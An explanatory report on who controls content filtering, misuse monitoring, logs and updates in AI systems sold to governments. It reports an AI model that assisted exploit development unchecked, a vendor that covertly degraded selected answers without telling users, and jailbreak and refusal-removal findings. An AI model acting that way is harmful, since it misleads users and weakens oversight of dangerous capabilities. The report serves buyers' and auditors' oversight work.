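# Who holds the safety controls when a country buys an AI system: integrated packages and modular systems compared

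## What a country buys: the layers of an AI system and three ways of supplying them

An AI system for government work uses hardware and software to turn a request from an official or a citizen into an answer, a document or an action. At its centre is a model, a large file of numbers produced by training. Around the model are the programs people type into, the servers that run it, the chips inside those servers, and the data centre that houses them. Few governments make all of this themselves. A government can instead buy an integrated package, in which one lead supplier sells compute, model, data tools, security and applications together, or a modular system, with parts from different makers.

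That choice affects price and delivery time. It also affects who can block a harmful answer, who notices when somebody abuses the system, who keeps the record of what happened, and who can alter the system or switch it off. These powers are safety controls. The control holder is the party able in practice to operate, inspect or change one of them.

The words "in practice" matter most in that definition. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, compliance, formal ownership) from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe a system's state, make decisions about it and act on them. The paper is mostly about power supply, cooling and optical cable, but the distinction applies here too. For example, a ministry can own every record under its contract but have no account that lets it open them.

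A hypothetical ministry of public administration wants an AI assistant for the staff of 40 agencies and expects 2 million requests a month. That averages 50,000 per agency, or roughly three a second across all agencies if nearly all of them arrive in office hours. The computing load is modest, but there is too much text for staff to review by hand, because at half a minute per exchange, a month's traffic would keep about 100 people busy full time. Software therefore has to do most of the filtering and monitoring, and somebody has to run that software.

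### One request, from the keyboard to the chip

A clerk at the pensions agency pastes in a pensioner's three-page letter appealing a decision and asks for a summary and a draft reply.

The application is the part the clerk sees. It takes the clerk's request, adds standing instructions about tone, language and subjects to avoid, fetches the pensioner's file and the relevant regulation, and combines everything into one block of text. It also sets which databases the assistant can reach and whether the assistant can use tool calls to take actions, such as sending the reply.

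The next layer is the gateway, a checkpoint between users and models where the buyer can filter and log requests. It confirms the clerk's identity, applies a usage limit, perhaps removes the pensioner's national identity number, and picks which model will get the request. A gateway works only if all requests pass through it, but an application can bypass it by calling a model's network address directly. If one of the 40 agencies sets up its application that way, the ministry's gateway has no record of that agency's traffic.

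A content filter then examines the text. This is software that blocks, alters or reroutes a request or answer because of what it contains. It is often a guard model, a smaller model that classifies a larger model's requests or answers. The filter may run in the ministry's gateway, the vendor's cloud, or both. A clerk whose request is refused usually can't tell where it was stopped.

The model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. Training also gives it tendencies, such as refusing certain requests, which every copy of the model file has. The model ordinarily stores nothing from the pensioner's letter, so any record of the exchange is in the application or a log.

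A model file does nothing until an inference server loads it onto chips and uses it to answer requests. The server cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), groups requests from many users to keep the chips busy, and generates each reply one token at a time. Its settings determine which version of the model runs, how long an answer can be and how much randomness goes into it. Encryption protects a pensioner's letter in transit and on disk, but the server normally has to work on readable text, so an administrator with enough access to the server can read every letter. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by using hardware to keep a program's memory encrypted even against the machine's operator. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends it for export packages where buyers worry about sovereignty.

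The inference server runs on the cloud, which consists of machines, storage and networks, along with the accounts and encryption keys that govern them. Administrators create, configure and stop machines through software called the control plane. Someone with the right account there can end the assistant's service by deleting a machine or revoking a key, without changing the model.

The chips do the arithmetic and come with drivers and firmware that their maker keeps revising. They also bring in the seller's government, whose law binds the vendor or chip maker regardless of the buyer's contract. For instance, a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US chip-export regulator, adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States (*Addressing Remote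 Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

The draft reply then goes back up the same path, passing through an output filter if there is one, and appears on the clerk's screen a few seconds after the request.

### Four controls, three questions

Content filtering acts on one exchange at a time. If the clerk had pasted in a letter containing hidden instructions to the assistant, or asked for something the ministry forbids, the filter could have caught it.

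Misuse monitoring looks for patterns of abuse or malfunction across many requests or accounts. If one account requests four thousand pensioners' addresses overnight, someone is probably stealing data, even though each request looks routine and would pass any sensible filter. Monitoring can also detect accidental faults, such as a sudden rise in refusals at the tax agency the morning after a software change.

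A log is a stored record of requests, answers, tool calls, versions and administrative changes. Buyers tend to forget everything but the requests and answers. Suppose the pensioner complains in March about a letter sent in January. To reconstruct why the assistant wrote what it did, an auditor needs not only the text of the exchange but also the model version, filter rules and standing instructions in force when the letter was written.

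Update authority is the technical and legal power to change, replace, suspend or withdraw a part of the system. A party can have the technical power without the legal power, or the reverse. For example, a vendor may be able to replace the model overnight without any contractual right to do so, and the ministry may have no means of stopping the replacement even though it has the right to refuse it. Update authority also affects the other controls, because a party that can replace the filter software or reconfigure the log can change what is blocked or recorded.

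For each control, an auditor needs to know who operates it, who can see it, and who can change it. These are often three different parties. Suppose the assistant begins to reject letters in which pensioners mention suicide. Pensions staff do receive such letters and have to answer them. The vendor's operations team runs the filter. The ministry can see that refusals have gone up, but it can't see the rule behind them. The threshold is part of a guard model from another company, and only that company's engineers can adjust it. A contract clause making the vendor "responsible for content filtering" would be accurate, but it would do little to help the staff because the vendor can't change the threshold.

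"Who can see it" covers both the control and its output. Someone may be able to read a list of blocked requests but not the rules that blocked them. Vendors have a reason to guard the rules, since a published filter is easier to evade. For update authority, "who can see it" means who learns of a change, and whether they learn before or after it takes effect. "Who can change it" means who can transfer the authority to approve updates to another party, which would require changing the accounts, signing keys and contract terms.

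### Three ways to supply it

A hosted package is an integrated package that the vendor runs on its own or a partner's machines and the buyer uses over a network. Salesforce, the American business-software company, is now offering one to foreign buyers. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* that the package runs on Hyperforce, the company's cloud architecture, on US infrastructure. Informatica handles data governance, and Agentforce, a Salesforce platform, runs AI agents on the company's own xGen models and on third-party models.

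A ministry that bought such a service would have little to install and no hardware to cool. Unless it negotiated otherwise, it would rely on the vendor for the filter, the inference server and everything below them. When a request goes to another company's model, the ministry also has to find out whether that company hosts the model itself, and so may apply its own filter and keep its own log, or whether Salesforce runs a copy. The product description is consistent with either arrangement.

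An on-site package is an integrated package that runs on the buyer's premises, sometimes with no outside connection. Microsoft extended its version, Sovereign Private Cloud, in February 2026. In *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, Phillips, the company's head of specialised clouds, says the package combines Azure Local for infrastructure, Microsoft 365 Local for email and documents, and Foundry Local for AI models. Foundry Local can now include large models on hardware from partners such as Nvidia, but only for "qualified customers".

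In the connected version, the control plane stays in a Microsoft cloud region and manages the customer's machines from there. In the disconnected version, it runs as a virtual machine on the customer's premises, and the cloud's control plane is not involved. Two ministries could therefore buy what looks like the same product and install the same hardware, yet differ in who can change the system. An auditor should first ask which version is running.

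Disconnection doesn't make the ministry self-sufficient. Phillips promises that Microsoft will support "deployments, updates and operational health", and also that customers "retain complete control over their data and hardware". Both can be true, but the second is a vendor's description of its own product, and it covers neither the model nor the software around it. Microsoft still writes the updates, though disconnection gives the customer physical control over whether and when to install them. Partners may also work on site. In Luxembourg, the telecoms firm Proximus pairs its own sovereign-cloud business with the Microsoft technology, so the staff nearest the machines could work for neither the ministry nor Microsoft.

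On-site supply also needs a building with enough cooling. Cruzes puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, which clusters of AI chips now commonly exceed. Three requests a second don't require a large cluster, but in a ministry with an old server room, inadequate cooling might still rule out on-site supply before any legal questions are settled. According to Cruzes, answering requests is easier to move between sites than training models, so a ministry could move its assistant elsewhere if it had the rights and the files.

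An assembled system is a modular system in which the buyer or its contractor chooses the parts and joins them, usually around an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the necessary hardware can download and run. In Singapore, for example, the government-funded programme AI Singapore publishes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It built several of them by further training other developers' open-weight models, first models from the American companies Meta and Google and then, in November 2025, Qwen, from China's Alibaba. The programme was able to switch to a different base model and continue its own work.

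SEA-LION is only a model, so a ministry that uses it still needs someone to supply the inference server, the gateway, the filter, the logs and the staff who look after them at night. Alibaba has no access to a copy of Qwen that runs on a ministry's own machines, so it can't withdraw or repair that copy.

### The American AI Exports Program

The largest organised effort to sell full packages is American. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI technology packages, meaning packages that include every layer. The department took proposals from April to June 2026, and its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. On 16 November the department named 33 consortia. The program is now called the American SI Exports Program because the US administration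 now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

The call for proposals, in the Federal Register (2026), requires each package to cover five layers:

1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, data-centre storage, cloud services and networking
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems
3. AI models and systems
4. Security and cybersecurity measures for the models and systems
5. Applications for particular uses, government administration among them

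This list is less specific than the clerk's request. It puts chips and cloud in one layer and has no separate layer for the gateway or the content filter, which a bidder could place under security, under applications, or inside the model supplier's service. Security in the official sense also differs from the safety of the system's answers. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page describes layer four as the components "supporting the integrity of the AI models, data, and underlying infrastructure", which means protection against intruders. A system can be secure in that sense and still send a pensioner dangerous advice. The anchor member, the company that leads the consortium, must describe its privacy and security measures in the proposal. But the notice doesn't require anyone to name the holder of the content filter, the misuse monitoring or the logs, so a buyer can't infer from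 the official designation that anybody has checked who holds them.

Designation helps the consortia sell their packages. US officials present the packages to foreign buyers as a menu, and the consortia may get referrals for federal financing and priority in export-licence reviews. Designation doesn't guarantee a licence or a loan, and, as IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out, it is not an export contract.

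The 33 groups are pre-set consortia, which are standing teams that can offer all five layers without a particular buyer in mind. A second kind, the on-demand consortium, forms for one deal. Under the terms the Department of Commerce (2026) set out in March, it has to cover only the layers that deal requires. Applications for on-demand consortia opened on 30 November 2026.

In October 2025, Commerce asked in a request for public comment, also published in the Federal Register, whether it should encourage modularity in the forming of consortia, and if so how. The eventual rules are looser than the phrase "full stack" suggests, even for the pre-set consortia. According to a client summary by the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a consortium must be able to provide all five layers, but a given sale can use a subset of them. Our invented ministry could therefore buy the chips, cloud and security from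 a pre-set consortium and put a model of its own choosing on top. The consortium might not offer a good price for that, and the wider case for and against full packages depends partly on such terms.

Chinese suppliers also sell in bundles, and a case in Malaysia shows how hard it can be to tell what a government has bought. In May 2025 a deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI project with servers running on Huawei's Ascend chips and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Her office soon withdrew the remarks about Huawei, and the trade ministry said the project was a private company's venture, not the government's. Ascend chips need Huawei's own supporting software, which ties the servers to one maker, but the model is less tied to the hardware because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models. A buyer could keep the model and, with some engineering,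 run it on other chips.

### How integrated is an integrated package?

A consortium is one offer by several firms. Under the Federal Register notice, it needs no particular legal structure and has no minimum or maximum number of members. The firm that supplies the largest share of each layer by value must belong to it, and one firm can fill several layers. A single company could therefore do nearly everything, or five or more could share the work under agreements that the buyer has never read. In its *FAQs*, the Department of Commerce says it expects membership agreements to exist and encourages anchor members to describe them, but this does not commit any particular firm to respond when the filter fails.

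Under the notice, the anchor member is "the single point of contact for the Program", meaning for the US government. The notice does not oblige it to answer to a foreign ministry for its partners' work, so a buyer who wants that has to write it into the contract. A buyer who deals with the same anchor twice may also get a different team. IANS counted 19 anchor companies for the 33 consortia, so several lead more than one, and a firm can play different roles in different groups.

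The buyer may not hear about the suppliers below the members. The proposal must also name the next two largest providers in the hardware, data and application layers, but the notice doesn't require this for the model and security layers, where a guard model or a monitoring service would most likely sit. Local implementation partners, the firms in the buyer's country that do deployment, integration, training and maintenance, mostly don't have to be named either. Yet a firm that does maintenance is quite likely to hold an administrator's password, so it could matter more to day-to-day control than the company whose logo is on the proposal.

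An American package can also include a foreign model. The model's owner must normally be at least 51 percent American, but an open-weight model can come from elsewhere if a qualifying firm does the deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support. A French open-weight model could therefore be the core of an American package. The rules exclude models from "countries of concern", which Pillsbury lists as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Maduro. This presumably rules out SEA-LION's Qwen version, because its base model is Chinese. In exceptional cases Commerce will also accept a foreign "national champion" as the main supplier of hardware or models, but only for sales to that company's home country. If the ministry's country had such a champion, the ministry could buy an American package with a domestic model.

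Assembled systems can end up creating the same dependence as packages. A ministry that hires one contractor to choose the model, run the inference server, write the filter rules and keep the logs has nominally bought a modular system. If only the contractor's staff know how the parts fit together, the ministry depends on the contractor about as much as it would on a package vendor, and the contractor may be a smaller and less experienced company. Cruzes treats sovereignty as a spectrum, based on which parts of the stack a country controls locally and which dependencies it accepts. An auditor can use the names of the three arrangements to decide roughly where on that spectrum to start looking.

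For the invented ministry, suppose three bids arrive, one of each kind. A first reading of who would run each layer might produce this:

| Layer | Hosted package | On-site package | Assembled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Vendor, with settings for the ministry | Ministry staff, on vendor software | Contractor |
| Gateway | Vendor, unless the ministry adds its own | Ministry | Ministry |
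| Content filter | Vendor or its model supplier | Ministry staff, on vendor software and rules | Contractor, with a guard model the ministry chose |
| Model | Vendor or its model supplier | Ministry holds a licensed copy | Ministry holds a downloaded copy |
| Inference server | Vendor | Local partner | Contractor |
| Cloud | Vendor or a partner | Ministry, if disconnected; shared with the vendor, if connected | Domestic data-centre company |
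| Chips | Vendor or a partner | Ministry | Domestic data-centre company |

The entries with an "or" or an "if" are the ones to ask the bidders about. For the American packages, a useful document should already exist, because every proposal to Commerce had to explain at a high level which entities will build, own, operate, deliver and support the package, including any cloud or managed-service arrangements. The ministry has no automatic right to see this explanation, since bidders can mark parts of a proposal as confidential. The ministry can ask the anchor member for a copy, and then ask for the same explanation for each control, with the names of the people who hold the accounts.

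## Content filtering: what is built into the model and what is placed around it

When the pensions agency's assistant refuses to process a letter that mentions suicide, the refusal may come from the model's training, a guard model or a rule in the application. An auditor has to find out which, because the effects of the developer's training move with the model file, while guard models and application rules stay with whoever runs them.

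### Four places to put a filter

The earliest point at which a developer can filter content is in the training data. Leaving out material such as working code for cyberattacks keeps the model from becoming as good at producing it. The gap is then part of the model's weights, so every downloaded copy has it and no setting turns it off. A ministry can't tell from looking at the file that anything is missing.

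Later in training, the developer gives the model examples of requests to decline and rewards it for declining them. The resulting trained refusals are also in the weights. They are tendencies rather than rules, so the model may comply with a reworded request or decline a harmless one that resembles a bad one. Anyone who has a copy of open weights can also remove the refusals, so a ministry that gets its copy through a contractor should compare the file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer publishes.

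A guard model, also called a classifier, is a separate program with its own file. Someone who downloads the main model gets the guard model only if the maker publishes or licenses that too.

The application's own rules, such as its standing instructions or a list of blocked words, come last. They belong to whoever built the application, and they come with a package but not with a bare model file.

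| Place | Goes with downloaded weights? | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | The developer, in a new model; anyone with open weights, by further training |
| Trained refusals | Yes, but removable | The developer, in a new version; anyone with open weights |
| Guard model | Only if its maker supplies it separately | Whoever runs it, within its settings; its maker beyond them |
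| Application rules | No | Whoever administers the application |

Much can depend on the guard model, as one pair of products shows. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted. If Anthropic installed the weights in a ministry's server room without the classifiers, the ministry would have something closer to Mythos than to Fable.

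### How a hosted filter works: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has described Fable's filters in more detail than most vendors do. Classifiers check whether a request involves cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model). They can also check the answer. If a classifier flags either one, it blocks Fable's response, and the system sends the request to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. The user gets a notice and then the weaker model's answer. According to Anthropic's early figures, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

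Rerouting is awkward for a ministry because the clerk receives a fluent answer from a model that the ministry may never have tested. If an agency reaches Fable through a programming interface, the agency's own application has to pass the notice on to the clerk. If a contractor forgets to program that, the clerk will not know that the filter acted, even though the vendor supplied the notice.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its blocking threshold well below the point where requests become dangerous, so it also blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls the range between the threshold and that point a safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

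The margin catches some dangerous requests that the classifier has slightly misjudged. It also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, so a successful one may give the attacker only the harmless material in the margin.

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one instance it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The report led to the US export controls that caused Fable's suspension that month. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it classed the bypass as minor. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

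That figure applies to only one technique, but in a sales presentation a buyer could easily mistake it for the share of all harmful requests that the classifier stops. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how much more often.

The wider evidence on the cyber classifiers is good. Outside testers in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test before launch. Anthropic thinks full resistance is probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive. All this testing concerned attacks on computers, so a ministry could not use it to judge how filters would handle letters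 that mention suicide.

The vendor can also change the filter's threshold after the sale. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block in August by rewriting the classifier's rules, taking comments from experts, making new training data from the rules and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related rerouting fell by about 85 percent. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly reach Fable, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

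If one of the ministry's 40 agencies deals with health, its staff would have had weaker answers to everyday medical questions for two months and better ones after that. Nobody at the ministry would have decided on either, and the ministry would have had just as little say if the answers had become worse.

A benchmark comparison gives a rough estimate of how much such a filter reduces performance. In September 2026 Anthropic released new versions of both products, again built on one model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. When Fable's cyber safeguards intervened, Claude Opus 4.8 finished the task. The filter probably accounts for most of the five-point difference. A pensions agency would lose much less, since its staff hardly ever ask for anything that looks like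 hacking, and a national cybersecurity agency might lose more.

### A filter that customers could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which applied to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. The model still answered these requests, but the system deliberately made the answers worse without telling the user.

Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI releases, quoted the passage from the system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with a model. The safeguard could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal signals while it worked, or apply a small piece of extra training. It did not switch users to a weaker model, so they received no notice. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

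Anthropic's covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 quickly drew angry objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way, and people who usually side with Anthropic on safety also objected. The company reversed the policy a day after launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff".

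*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) records Anthropic's argument for keeping the safeguard hidden. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make one robust enough. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms. Under the new policy, users can see when a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, and the API returns a reason. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as a result.

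The pensions ministry would have received almost no weakened answers, because its staff don't build AI models, although a rate of 0.03 percent would imply 600 a month on 2 million requests. Anthropic disclosed the policy on launch day in the 319-page system card. The episode matters because it shows that a vendor can lower the quality of selected answers on a hosted service, and that the customer can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary poor one.

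Testing helps only a little here, because a ministry that sends the same questions every week to check for a drop in quality has to guess which subjects to include. It would do better to ask the vendor for a list of every kind of intervention on the service, including those aimed at other customers, and for a machine-readable notice each time one occurs.

### Applying for a looser filter

Some hosted services let the customer adjust the filter. On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for running AI models, the content filters are now called Guardrails. Every customer can set the filters' severity thresholds, which determine how serious content must be before a filter acts. To handle the suicide letters, the ministry's administrator could start by adjusting these thresholds.

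If the loosest setting still blocked the letters, the ministry would need Microsoft's approval to turn the Guardrails off, even partly. Only customers managed by a Microsoft account team or belonging to an eligible programme can apply. A ministry with a large contract would probably qualify, though a small agency that bought its subscription online probably would not. The ministry would fill in a form and wait for a decision. Changes to abuse monitoring require a separate form.

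These rules cover the models that Microsoft classes as sold by Azure, its cloud business. Foundry also offers Fable, whose classifiers Anthropic wrote and trained. A ministry using Fable through Foundry should ask which company's filter stopped a request before filling in any company's form.

Anthropic gives approved organisations access to Mythos, a product with looser filters. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, both recently expanded. In September, only some US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government on admitting foreign ones. A foreign ministry whose cybersecurity team wanted help with penetration testing (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses) might therefore need the cooperation of the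 US government as well as Anthropic.

### What comes in the box on site

An on-site package puts the model in the ministry's building but may not include the content filter. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older version of the Foundry portal, describes filtering that depends on where the model runs. When Microsoft hosts the model and the customer pays per use, Azure AI Content Safety, a separate service that is not part of the model file, screens prompts and answers if filtering is on. A customer who downloads a model chooses where to run it and is responsible for how it processes data.

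Microsoft's documentation for hosted models doesn't establish which filters come with a disconnected installation of Foundry Local. A disconnected machine can't call a filter in Microsoft's cloud, so unless the package includes a local copy of the filter, the ministry has only the model's trained refusals and whatever rules its own staff write. The same is true of any other vendor's disconnected product. The bidder should state in writing the name and version of each filter, the languages its maker has tested it in, and whether it works without a network connection.

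The ministry can check the answer itself. It needs a few hundred requests that the assistant should refuse and a few hundred that it should answer, including some real letters from pensioners in distress with the names removed. Staff send the set directly to the inference server, then through the gateway, then through the application. If a refusal occurs at the server, it comes from the model or from a guard model attached to the server. If it first occurs at the gateway, it comes from the gateway's filter, and if it first occurs in the application, it comes from an application rule.

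Buyers who run a model on site can send a set of test requests straight to its inference server, then send the same set to the vendor's hosted version of the model. If the hosted version blocks requests that the on-site copy answers, the vendor probably uses a filter that it didn't supply with the on-site copy. Buyers of a hosted package can seldom do the first test, because the vendor won't usually give them direct access to its inference server.

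### The assembled system starts with whatever is in the weights

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model gets only the filtering that the developer trained into it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has published a rare measurement of how much protection this training gives against one kind of harm.

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the skill to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained without the cuts.

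The comparison used an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3 percent. Without the cuts, then, the new training would have added 57 points, and the cuts removed fewer than ten of them, or about a sixth. Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep a freely available model from pushing the limits of what such models can do in hacking, and a rival open model from DeepSeek had already scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count. Moonshot also argues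 that open models help defenders, for example those checking old code that nobody has reviewed for years.

Data removal appeals to buyers because it needs no upkeep or vendor and won't block legitimate messages, such as a pensioner's letter. But it weakens the model for defenders and attackers alike. It also does nothing to prevent the harms a ministry is most likely to encounter, such as an assistant giving out a citizen's address or confidently misstating an appeal deadline.

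Trained refusals may not add much. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without objecting or being blocked by its safeguards. K3.1 Pro may behave differently, but the ministry would have to test it to know, and many Chinese models have little published testing to start from. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. The developers may have run tests privately, and the count includes many old models that no ministry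 would now consider. Even so, a ministry that picks a Chinese base model should budget for its own tests.

The ministry should also budget for a guard model. Several are free to download. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its operator can choose whether to block controversial text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy along with each piece of text, so the ministry could exempt letters about suicide by editing a paragraph of that policy. Meta's Llama Guard 3 officially supports eight languages, while Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects.

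A guard model may be inaccurate even in a language its maker lists as supported. Guard models learn from labelled examples, which are most plentiful in English, and they usually do worse in languages with fewer examples. Official letters can also be difficult because they contain legal formulas, dialect, and sentences that switch language halfway. Published scores on other people's test sets can help a ministry draw up a shortlist, but it needs results from its own letters to choose a model.

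### What a threshold means at 2 million requests a month

Suppose that 0.1 percent of the ministry's requests are harmful, that the filter catches 95 percent of those, and that it wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. These figures are invented, but the filter's accuracy would be good enough for a vendor to advertise.

Of 2 million requests a month, 2,000 are harmful. The filter blocks 1,900 of these and lets 100 through. It also wrongly blocks 1 percent of the 1,998,000 harmless requests, which is 19,980 a month, or about 500 per agency. Only about one in twelve blocked requests is harmful.

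A filter that catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones is a good filter, but harmful requests are so rare that most of the requests it blocks are harmless. A single accuracy figure is useless here for the same reason. This filter makes the right decision on 99 percent of requests, while a filter that never blocked anything would be right on 99.9 percent.

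Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two are equally invented:

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests blocked | Hours to review every block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 85% | 0.2% | 300 | 3,996 | 47 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 100 | 19,980 | 182 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 20 | 99,900 | 849 |

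The last column assumes half a minute per blocked request. Reviewing every block and releasing the mistakes would take slightly more than one full-time employee at the middle setting and about five at the strict setting. Going from middle to strict stops 80 more harmful requests a month and blocks almost 80,000 more harmless ones. That may well be worth it if the harmful requests are attempts to copy the pension register, but it surely isn't if they are rude language. This is a decision about public services, which an engineer at a vendor is poorly placed to make.

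An average can also hide a much higher error rate for one group. Suppose a tenth of the requests are in a minority language, and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent for those requests and 1 percent for the rest. The overall rate rises to 1.4 percent, which few people would notice on a dashboard, but the minority-language requests account for more than a third of those wrongly blocked (9,990 of 27,972). The ministry should therefore ask for both error rates for each language.

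The ministry also needs enough test cases. If a filter wrongly blocks 10 out of 1,000 harmless test letters, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. At the ministry's volume, that is between about 10,000 and 37,000 wrongly blocked requests a month. The ministry would learn almost nothing about false alarms from a demonstration with 50 letters.

### Who may move the threshold

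| Change | Hosted package | On-site package | Assembled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the application's rules | Vendor, with settings for the ministry | Ministry staff, in the vendor's software | Contractor |
| Move the guard model's threshold | Ministry, where the vendor offers a setting; otherwise vendor | Ministry staff, if the filter runs locally | Contractor, on the ministry's instructions |
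| Turn the guard model off or retrain it | Vendor, sometimes on application | Depends on the licence and on who holds the administrator's account | Contractor or ministry |
| Change the trained refusals | Model developer | Model developer, in a new version | Anyone who holds the weights |

In every arrangement, the ministry can make filtering stricter by adding its own filter at the gateway, but it can't loosen a vendor's filter that way, because a request has to get past both. A second filter also adds false alarms. If two filters each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless requests, and their mistakes don't overlap, the monthly total of false alarms rises from 19,980 to almost 40,000. In practice the mistakes would overlap somewhat, because both filters tend to misclassify the same odd letters. That lowers the total, but it also means the second filter catches fewer of the harmful requests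 that the first one missed.

When the filter blocks the suicide letters, the arrangements differ mainly in how long a correction takes and who could prevent a bad correction. On a hosted service with an adjustable threshold, the ministry's administrator might fix the problem in an afternoon. Where only the vendor can retrain the classifier, the ministry has to wait its turn, and users of Fable waited two months for a correction that covered ordinary medical questions. With an on-site package, the ministry's staff can probably move the threshold but may need the vendor if the loosest setting still blocks the letters.

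The contractor for an assembled system could make the change within minutes. The contractor could also loosen the filter for everything else at the same time, by accident or to stop the complaints, and no vendor would object. So the ministry should name an official to approve each threshold change, and have the contractor rerun the whole test set, in every language, before the change goes live.

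## Monitoring for misuse and malfunction: who can see how the system is used

Someone has to compare exchanges to notice that one account has requested four thousand pensioners' addresses overnight. This means comparing an account's activity with its own past activity, one agency's use with that of the other 39, and this week's use with last week's. A filter can't do this because it checks each exchange separately.

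A thief who spreads requests over many accounts and days is harder to catch than one who takes everything at once. Suppose 20,000 staff use the ministry's assistant, each making about 100 requests a month, or five per working day. A thief who takes 4,000 addresses in one night with one stolen password makes 800 times as many requests as an average clerk makes in a day. With 40 stolen passwords and 20 working days, the thief needs only five lookups per account per day, which probably wouldn't trigger an alarm that checks each account separately. Somebody might still notice that the 40 accounts are going through the register in alphabetical order, but only by comparing several weeks of records from all 40.

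Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company stores traffic from its strongest models because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough. Anthropic has also seen misuse through credentials stolen from business customers. The thief may simply want free computing. Amazon Web Services' *Resource Hijacking* describes how someone who controls a customer's cloud identity can use it to run models and sell access to others, while the customer pays the bill.

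Monitoring also has to find unintended faults. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes mistakes and unauthorised actions among the things a monitor should detect. At the ministry, the assistant might start quoting last year's appeal deadline, or send replies that no clerk has approved. Neither fault breaks a vendor's usage policy, so a vendor that looks only for policy violations would probably miss both.

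### What each layer can see

| Layer | What its operator can see | What its operator usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The clerk, the agency, the case file and the purpose of the request | Other agencies' applications |
| Gateway | Traffic from every agency that goes through it | Traffic that bypasses it; often the purpose |
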